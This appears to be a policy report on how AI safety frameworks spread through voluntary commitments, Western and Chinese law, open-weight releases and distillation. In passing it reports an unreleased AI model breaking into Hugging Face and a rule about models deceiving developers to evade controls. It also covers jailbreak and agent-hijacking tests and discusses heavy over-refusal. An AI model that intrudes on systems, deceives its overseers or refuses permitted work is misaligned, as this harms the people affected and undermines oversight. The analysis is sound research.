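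Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All of them described what their models can do, which is close to advertising. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, but half of the companies scored well because they made no models of that kind.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because the researchers counted only published evidence, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any. Companies have the strongest case for secrecy about how they protect model weights, since too much detail could help a thief. Even so, at least one company published enough to satisfy the researchers on each of the three questions about protecting weights.

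The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven companies to sign also scored higher than the eight that followed, 69% against 45%. In Responsible Care, by contrast, dirtier firms were more likely to join. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven AI companies were already doing more of what they committed to. But six of those seven were the Forum's members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so signing early does not seem to have made much difference by itself.

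Like the early Responsible Care codes, the commitments had no outside check or penalty. Their wording was often vague. Companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for example, and the researchers had to decide what counted as doing so. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though its encrypted messages make abuse harder to detect.

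The researchers recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would show that it did. They also suggest a deadline, such as a public report due six months after signing. Such a report would let outsiders catch some broken promises, but the company would still be reporting on itself.

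## What legal duties spread, and to whom

In September 2025 California made safety frameworks a legal duty for some AI companies, an idea legislators took from the companies themselves. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, describes the major developers' voluntary frameworks as "an industry best practice" but finds that not every developer was reporting enough to protect the public.

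The threat of a fine does little to improve safety if the law covers only companies that already follow the practice, or if a company can comply by promising very little.

### What the rules require

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

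Independent experts wrote a code of practice that gives companies one way to comply. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. They write a framework, plus a risk report for each model, and send both to the Commission's AI Office, though the public may see only summaries.

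The American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, repeat California's definitions almost word for word. In all three states, a company has to publish a framework only if it has trained a model above that threshold and if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million the year before.

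| | European Union | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | over 10^25 operations | over 10^26 | over 10^26 | over 10^26 |
| Revenue at which a framework is compulsory | any | over $500m | over $500m | over $500m |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly compliance audit | no | no | no | from 2028 |
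| Highest fine | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| In force in December 2026 | yes | yes | no, starts on 1 January 2027 | no, starts in 2027 and 2028 |

An American framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessors and the theft of model weights. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, about which outsiders would otherwise learn little.

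The states define a reportable incident narrowly. It generally has to involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single event could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify only under this rule about deception.

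New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts before operating a frontier model there. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Legislators in New York and California removed several stronger provisions. New York's original law set fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also required audits until negotiators dropped them under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A California State Assembly committee had proposed audits from 2030, but the state's final law doesn't require them.

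Illinois kept its audit requirement. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and must assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power. The developer publishes the report with redactions. It cannot tie the auditor's pay to the findings, but it still chooses and pays the auditor. The same arrangement led auditors in Gujarat to write flattering pollution reports. A draft federal bill would have the government license the auditors, and Virginia has told officials to study the same idea, according to DLA Piper (2026).

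### How far Europe has enforced its rules

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, order safeguards, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", with these powers in reserve.

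The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Campaigners and researchers, including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

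That would take more staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. A report by the campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Who signed the European code

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

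Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they must demonstrate compliance by other means, and that companies without a systemic-risk model may choose whether to sign the safety chapter. A small company's name on the list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that it tests for severe risks.

Six of the twelve companies with published frameworks signed the code in full, and xAI signed in part. Mistral also signed but has published no framework. It could have sent one to the AI Office without outsiders knowing, so the European rules may have spread the practice further than counts of published frameworks show.

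Unlike most voluntary frameworks, the code also requires companies to say who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. Companies must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns these duties into a detailed checklist. Such rules could help most with governance, where the frameworks fall furthest below the peer ceiling. However, a regulator can check whether a risk officer exists more easily than whether the chief executive listens to that officer.

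### Which developers the laws reach

The thresholds affect four kinds of developer very differently.

| Developer | European safety duties | Duty to publish a framework in the three American states |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, a leader | Yes, and it signed the code | Yes |
| Amazon, a large second-tier firm | For any model with systemic risk, and it signed the code | If it trains a model above 10^26 operations |
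| Magic, a start-up that makes coding models | Only for a model with systemic risk | Not while its revenue is $500m or less |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer | Only for a model with systemic risk, and it has not signed | Only above both thresholds, and hard to enforce |

Amazon easily exceeds the revenue threshold because the law counts the whole group's revenue, not just that of the team that builds models. Magic almost certainly falls below the threshold, so its published framework would remain voluntary in all three states even if the company built one of the world's most capable models.

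A start-up could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Investors could provide that money before the company had sold anything. The start-up would still have to publish a basic description of the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules.

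California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. SB 53 acknowledges that models built by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Starting in January 2027, state officials must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 was among the best open-weight models of its time, but training it took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. This estimate uses a common formula: six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one), times the number of tokens in its training data. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's later models may have used more compute.

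Even when a foreign model exceeds the thresholds, enforcement is difficult. The EU's powers apply wherever the developer has its headquarters, and a company can be fined for refusing to provide information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission could stop the developer from offering the model in Europe, but it could not recover copies that people had already downloaded. In California, the attorney general would have to sue, then collect the fine from a company that might have no office or assets there. An American cloud company that only hosts the model does not have to write a framework for it, because it is not the developer.

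The laws have more influence over foreign companies that sell to American businesses. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a company that avoided those states would lose many potential customers.

### Whether the law raises the bottom

There is little public sign so far that these laws have led more companies to write safety frameworks, although supporters can argue that the laws help most at companies that never wrote one, because those companies now have to. METR's count of published frameworks has stayed at twelve, even though the European duties have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026.

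The thresholds explain much of this. Most companies that clearly exceed them had already published a framework, while many of those without one are foreign, small or both. Alibaba has no framework, although its revenue is far above $500 million. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so they can't tell whether it is breaking the law or falls outside it.

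The laws probably do more to keep companies from abandoning the practice than to spread it. A covered company can't withdraw its framework, and in California it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Companies that grow past the thresholds will also have to comply.

Existing frameworks may also have improved. Four companies, including Meta, published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached. Meta was also the only company whose overall grade from the Future of Life Institute rose. Its higher grade is consistent with the law pushing a lagging company to improve, but this is a single small gain with several possible causes.

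### Whether fines reward vague promises

If companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, they can reduce the risk by promising less. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days late. That would violate a framework that set a fixed interval, though the violation might not be worth prosecuting. If the framework had promised only "regular" evaluations, it would be hard to call the round late.

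Audits could strengthen the incentive to keep promises vague. According to NYU Stern's account of the Illinois law, auditors will check each company against its own standards, so a precise promise gives them more to fault. But auditors can also recommend improvements, and the developer has to publish their report, which may embarrass a company whose framework contains very little.

The size of the fine matters too. California's $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. The firm in the earlier example needed another $20 million a year in rewards or penalties before a set of safeguards paid for itself, so even if it were sure to be fined $1 million, that would close only a twentieth of the gap. A company with $5 billion in turnover could face a European fine of $150 million, and a 13% chance of paying that would be enough to close the gap. California's fine is probably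 too small to change much by itself, for better or worse, although lawyers may worry more about the private lawsuits and bad publicity that follow a proven violation.

Frameworks revised since the European duties began show changes in both directions.

| Revised framework | Fines possible at the time | More definite | Less definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | None yet | | Notifying law enforcement, outside tests of safeguards |
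| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | None yet | | Danger level for AI research, names of internal councils |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | California | Regular public risk reports | Promise to pause |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | California | Earlier warning levels, stronger security | |

xAI's change came only weeks after it said it would sign the safety chapter of the European code, an announcement covered in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). But nobody could yet fine xAI or Google DeepMind when they weakened their wording, and Google DeepMind tightened its framework after California could. Both companies may have been anticipating fines, so the timing does not settle the question. It does show that companies can become vaguer without an immediate legal threat, and more precise despite one.

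Anthropic's second framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, is better evidence for the objection. SB 53 enforces only the compliance framework, so a company that makes more ambitious promises in a separate document can't be fined under the law simply for breaking them. It could still be fined for a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Legislators can discourage vague frameworks by setting minimum content. California requires companies to describe how they "approach" each of the ten subjects, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one. New York's wording gives its regulator more reason to reject an empty document, though Morrison Foerster calls the two states' required frameworks identical. New York's regulator can also write further rules. In Europe, the Commission can judge whether a company has managed its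 risks adequately, whatever the company promised in its framework. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the code.

### China's separate route

China regulates far more of its developers than the American states do, but mostly for different risks. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if their service could influence public opinion. Under technical guidelines from 2024, they should sample at least 1,000 of a model's answers, and at least 90% should be acceptable. Companies check the answers for politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, among other things.

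These duties have no threshold for revenue or computing power, so they apply to start-ups and second-tier companies that the American laws would not cover. But a model could pass the content review and still help someone plan a sophisticated cyberattack. The review also applies only to services for the Chinese public, so it does not cover weights that a company posts for users abroad.

China's standards bodies have paid more attention to severe risks. In March 2026, TC260, the main body for AI safety standards, set up a dedicated working group under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published in April included AI agents, safety guardrails and data protection, but did not name biological weapons or loss of control. Most national standards are recommendations,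 although regulators can draw on them when they review a service.

| Chinese measure | Legally binding | Severe risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and content review | Yes | Few, since it concentrates on content |
| TC260's governance framework, version 2.0 (September 2025) | No | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Test suite from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (February 2026) | No | Deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse |
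| Industry ministry's planned test suite (July 2026) | No | None by name, though it tests resistance to jailbreaks |

The Academy, a state-backed institute, has published results without naming the companies. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks on its list. The ministry's planned test suite would cover 31 risks in areas such as content, privacy and fairness, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

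Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that in September 2026 Chinese regulators were investigating two leading domestic developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, over data that may have reached Anthropic. The investigation concerns the movement of data, not what the companies' models can do.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. It is not yet clear which severe risks a law would cover. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed requiring developers to monitor foundation models for catastrophic failures and loss of control. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law wants rules on emergency response and on who is accountable for extreme risks.

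## What this predicts for open-weight and second-tier developers

Many of the developers that the new laws barely reach release open-weight models, and the best of these models are now only months behind the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

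### How long a leader's safeguards protect

Raschka measures the lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high as an open-weight model on an index of many tests. The lag then grows daily until a better open model comes out. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind their best internal models is probably longer.

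Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability from January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8–10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions.

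Cybersecurity matters more for safety, and the gap is wider there. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, and the leading models had since reached 171, though some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

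Nobody knows whether the gap will keep shrinking. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend in past lags on one index and forecast that the lag would reach zero on that date. Raschka later calculated a lag of 93 days for the same date. Dborin himself had doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as far as nine months behind.

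AISI treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. Suppose defenders need nine months after a leading model's release to prepare for its new abilities. If an equally capable open model appears after six and a half months, attackers have two and a half months to use it against unprepared targets, and if it appears after three months, they have six months.

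Limits on closed models still matter while a leading firm is ahead, because its newest abilities stay behind its safeguards until others catch up. Even a three-month lead is enough time to fix many security flaws, though it is far too short for slower work such as replacing a hospital's old computers. Some commentators disagree, and conclude that such limits no longer matter much. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* said so in June 2026 about Anthropic's restrictions on who could use Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity.

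How much time a leader's delayed release gives defenders depends partly on whether open-weight developers learn from the leader's public model. If they work independently, their models will arrive on the same day whether or not Anthropic waits six weeks, so the delay helps only if defenders can use Anthropic's model in the meantime. If they learn partly from the public model, the delay slows them down too.

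A short lag can also weaken the leaders' own safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both allow themselves to consider how well rivals guard comparable models. With a lag of three months, a comparable model without safeguards soon exists for all but the newest abilities.

### Which practices survive the release of weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up many of the safeguards in a typical framework.

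| Practice | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Still works, if testers assume that users will remove the safeguards and train the model further |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Affects every copy |
| Releasing in stages | Works until the last stage |
| Training the model to refuse | Comes with the weights, but is often easy to reverse |
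| Filters and monitoring | Work only where the person running the model chooses to use them |
| Banning abusive users | Works only on the developer's own service |
| Fixing a weakness | The developer can publish a new version, but the old copies remain |
| Withdrawing the model | Impossible |

Open-weight developers therefore have particular trouble knowing what to copy. The frameworks score highest on security measures, but many of these protect weights from theft and serve no purpose once the developer has released the weights. A small company that copied Anthropic's whole document would be promising many things it could not do.

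For an open-weight developer, almost everything depends on the decision to release, because published weights can't be withdrawn. Suppose a developer misses a dangerous ability that causes $10 million of harm a month. If the model runs only on the developer's servers and the developer notices the problem after two months, it can withdraw the model and limit the harm to $20 million. If it has published the weights and people use them for two years, the harm comes to $240 million. An open-weight developer therefore has reason to test more carefully than a closed one with the same model, but so far most open-weight developers appear to test less.

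OpenAI ran a more careful test before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming that someone outside would try the same. That version was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's "High" level, though in biology it may have gone slightly beyond existing open models. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release, but a series of small gains in capability could add up to a large one.

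Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills by filtering its training data, so that users have none to unlock later. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of the models, they first removed texts that could teach skills relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities.

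The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. These models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge. Filtering is less suited to preventing hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

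Z.ai tried a staged release in August 2026, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay before, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also added a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to make it refuse malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights. The delay was fairly short too. By October the weights had been public for more than a month, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

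### What developers have published, and how their models behave

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety test results that it could match to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) adds that just nine had results at or before launch, when they could have influenced the decision to release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

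The companies may have tested many of these models without publishing anything. The count also probably exaggerates the gap, because it goes back to 2021, before anyone had a frontier safety framework, and because developers often publish a model in several sizes, the smallest of which need little testing for severe risks. A count of the strongest models from the past year would be a better measure. But nine out of 857 is too few for publishing results at launch to have been normal practice at these companies.

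Outsiders can also test open models. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model.

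A model that refuses everything is not ideal either. When OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Refusal rates show whether a developer tried to prevent misuse, but not how many legitimate users its model turned away.

Other tests of recent Chinese models showed similar weaknesses. Pelrine's *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards failed almost completely under attack and that the model still had a publicly known weakness from its predecessor. AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered when it tested open models' hacking skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, for instance through instructions hidden in an email. CAISI notes that Z.ai had reported no agent security results of its own.

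But Chinese developers differ from one another. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports the results of a safety comparison of several models that Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing, ran in November 2025.

| Model | Developer | Safe responses | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | over 99% | 97% |
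| DeepSeek v3.2 | DeepSeek | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |

MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments and never published a framework, yet its M2 model did as well as Anthropic's on the test. This is the reverse of decoupling, since the company seems to have had at least one safety practice without a published framework. The test covered only the models as their developers supplied them, so it can't show how M2 behaves after someone has trained the refusals out of it.

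### Chinese pledges and Western laggards

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drafted by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find flaws and be more open about their safety work. These promises resemble those American companies made to the White House. They do not require a company to publish thresholds for severe risks, and SemiAnalysis's count suggests that openness remains limited.

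A Chinese developer that wants a safety framework can now adopt a Chinese one instead of copying an American one. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards. The lab also tested recent models from several countries against the framework. None crossed a red line, but the testers could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

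Chinese groups published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which draws on Concordia AI's database. Many of the papers closely parallel Western ones. China therefore has far more people who know how to test for severe risks than its companies' publications suggest, although many may work at universities and institutes rather than at developers.

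Official support has been less certain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes and judged that the government's immediate priority was economic growth and that it backed the institute mainly to take part in international discussions. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also runs mostly anonymous tests, so a company that does badly suffers no public embarrassment.

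Many Western developers also lag. France's Mistral has no published framework. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each effective on many kinds of request. Because these models are closed, xAI and Google can at least patch them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 leading AI agents, built mainly in the US and China, had safety documents specific to the agent.

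A developer's nationality therefore predicts its conduct only roughly. Chinese companies are more likely to publish weights and less likely to publish test results, but a small American developer can have as little reason to pay for safeguards as a Chinese one.

### Why customers buy open models anyway

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's summary, both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform well. The examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

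The report is political, and its examples don't show how common the practice is. Nobody has complete figures, because anyone can run a downloaded model on their own machines without telling its developer, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out. Still, the political report's reasons are consistent with the price differences. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

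An open-weight developer can expect almost no reward from its customers for safeguards that mainly protect strangers, and may even be penalized for them. Stricter refusals make a model less useful to researchers and security teams. Buyers who worry about misuse on their own websites can add a filter themselves, such as the one Mistral has released for anyone to download. Such a filter protects the buyer's service but doesn't stop a criminal who runs the same model at home.

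The House chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would make the US government a gatekeeper, but it would exclude models based on where they come from rather than how their developers tested them. Moonshot would be shut out even if it adopted every practice in Anthropic's framework, so the ban would give it no reason to adopt them. A rule that admitted any model with independent test results would give Chinese and American developers the same incentive, though it would not address the chairs' worry about depending on a rival country.

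### How distillation passes on ability without safeguards

A developer can catch up faster through distillation, training its model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it. One American official told Reuters that the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

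Distillation copies a model's capabilities much more readily than the safeguards around it. A company that collects a million of Claude's answers about programming doesn't get Anthropic's filters, account bans, alarms, or the staff who investigate those alarms. The company could also train its own model on Claude's refusals, but it would have to choose to, and most of its customers won't ask for that.

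General Motors had to learn some of Toyota's way of working with people to catch up, but a developer that distils a leading firm's model can skip much of that learning. The developer's engineers may never have seen the experiments that showed the leading firm's staff what the model could do, so their own model can have a dangerous ability they never looked for.

If distillation matters as much as Washington says, a crackdown on it should widen the lag. Ahmed lists such a crackdown and American limits on chip exports among the reasons Chinese developers may fall further behind. A longer lag would give defenders more time but would not improve any developer's safeguards.

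### The case for open weights

Open-weight models have benefits that no closed model can fully match. AISI notes that users can run them without sending private data to anyone, adapt them to specialized tasks and rely on them not to change. Safety researchers also need access to weights for some of their work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of work that large companies had little commercial reason to do, such as building speech models for te reo Māori in New Zealand. In East Africa, farmers can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone with no signal.

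Supporters also worry about who would control AI if the strongest models stayed closed. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that everyone should have cheap, open access to frontier AI, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his post, which spread widely in China. Developers who share this view may see a leading firm's safety practices as an excuse to keep control, so Anthropic's example could discourage them from adopting those practices.

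The harms so far have been smaller than some people feared. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in October 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April. He considered GLM-5.3 similarly strong and saw little sign that its release had changed much. After a run of serious software flaws came to light later that month, he mostly stood by this view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" undersold the disruption for anyone not expecting it.

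His evidence has some weight, because several prominent people had predicted a disaster. But two months is a short time, and GLM-5.3 scored five points below the first Mythos model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. It can still do harm. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how it turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, at roughly $1,000 for each of six versions. An attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website, as Lambert says. The argument also has little bearing on biology, where there may be no equivalent of a quick software update.

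Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different targets. Open models are likely to help organisations that have security teams and to hurt those that lack the resources to defend themselves.

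A developer could still release the weights of models that are well below any dangerous threshold and withhold only the few that are not, as long as it tests them well enough to know the difference.

### Five predictions

**Safety frameworks will spread before the testing they describe.** A company can write a framework in a few weeks, but testing every major release takes specialists and computing power year after year. Customers and officials can also check that a framework exists far more easily than they can judge a test. Among second-tier developers that now have neither, more should have published a framework by the end of 2027 than routinely publish severe-risk test results at launch. A new count like SemiAnalysis's could prove this wrong if it showed that most of these developers' major releases came with results while the number of frameworks had barely risen. MiniMax's good scores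 without a framework are a reason for some doubt.

**If model hosts and cloud companies required safety testing, they would change more developers' conduct than the leaders' example will.** Open-weight developers want users, and most users find models through a few large sites and cloud services. If one of these required test results before listing a powerful model, it could affect hundreds of developers at once, much as Google's rules for bulk email affected many senders. It may never try, because it would lose some developers to a less demanding host. The prediction would be wrong if a major host required results for a year and developers went elsewhere or uploaded empty reports, or if several laggards began serious testing with no customer, host or regulator asking for it. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 might be an early case of the second, though outsiders can't tell who, if anyone, had asked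 for it.

**Distillation will keep spreading abilities to other developers faster than it spreads safeguards.** The copying company wants the abilities, and the safeguards mostly sit outside the answers it copies. Testers could check this by comparing models known to be distilled with the models they were distilled from. If the copies refused dangerous requests as reliably as the originals, and kept refusing after some further training, safeguards would be spreading along with abilities, contrary to the prediction. If leading firms blocked most distillation and other developers still lagged by three or four months, those developers must have been getting their abilities mainly in some other way, which would undermine the claim that distillation spreads them.

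**Open-weight developers will be more willing to delay releases than to filter training data.** A company can decide on a delay in the last week before release, announce it and get credit for it. It has to decide on filtering before training starts, at the risk of making the model worse at ordinary biology, and hardly any customer will notice the benefit. Unfortunately, only filtering continues to offer protection after the weights are public. The prediction would be wrong if Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba described filtered training data in their next model reports but still published the weights on launch day.

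**Chinese developers will respond to Beijing more than to Anthropic.** The Chinese government can stop a company from offering its model to the public, and its current rules have already made content tests routine. Official concern about severe risks is growing. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could come to threaten human survival, although *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the journal did not call for slowing down and that some readers took the warning as the journal's own view. Columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor issue. If regulators made tests for weapons and loss of control compulsory, the large companies would probably be running them within a year. It would count against the prediction if companies widely published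 such tests while they were still voluntary, or if they ignored a binding rule. Outsiders might not find out that a rule was being ignored, because the results could go only to the regulator.
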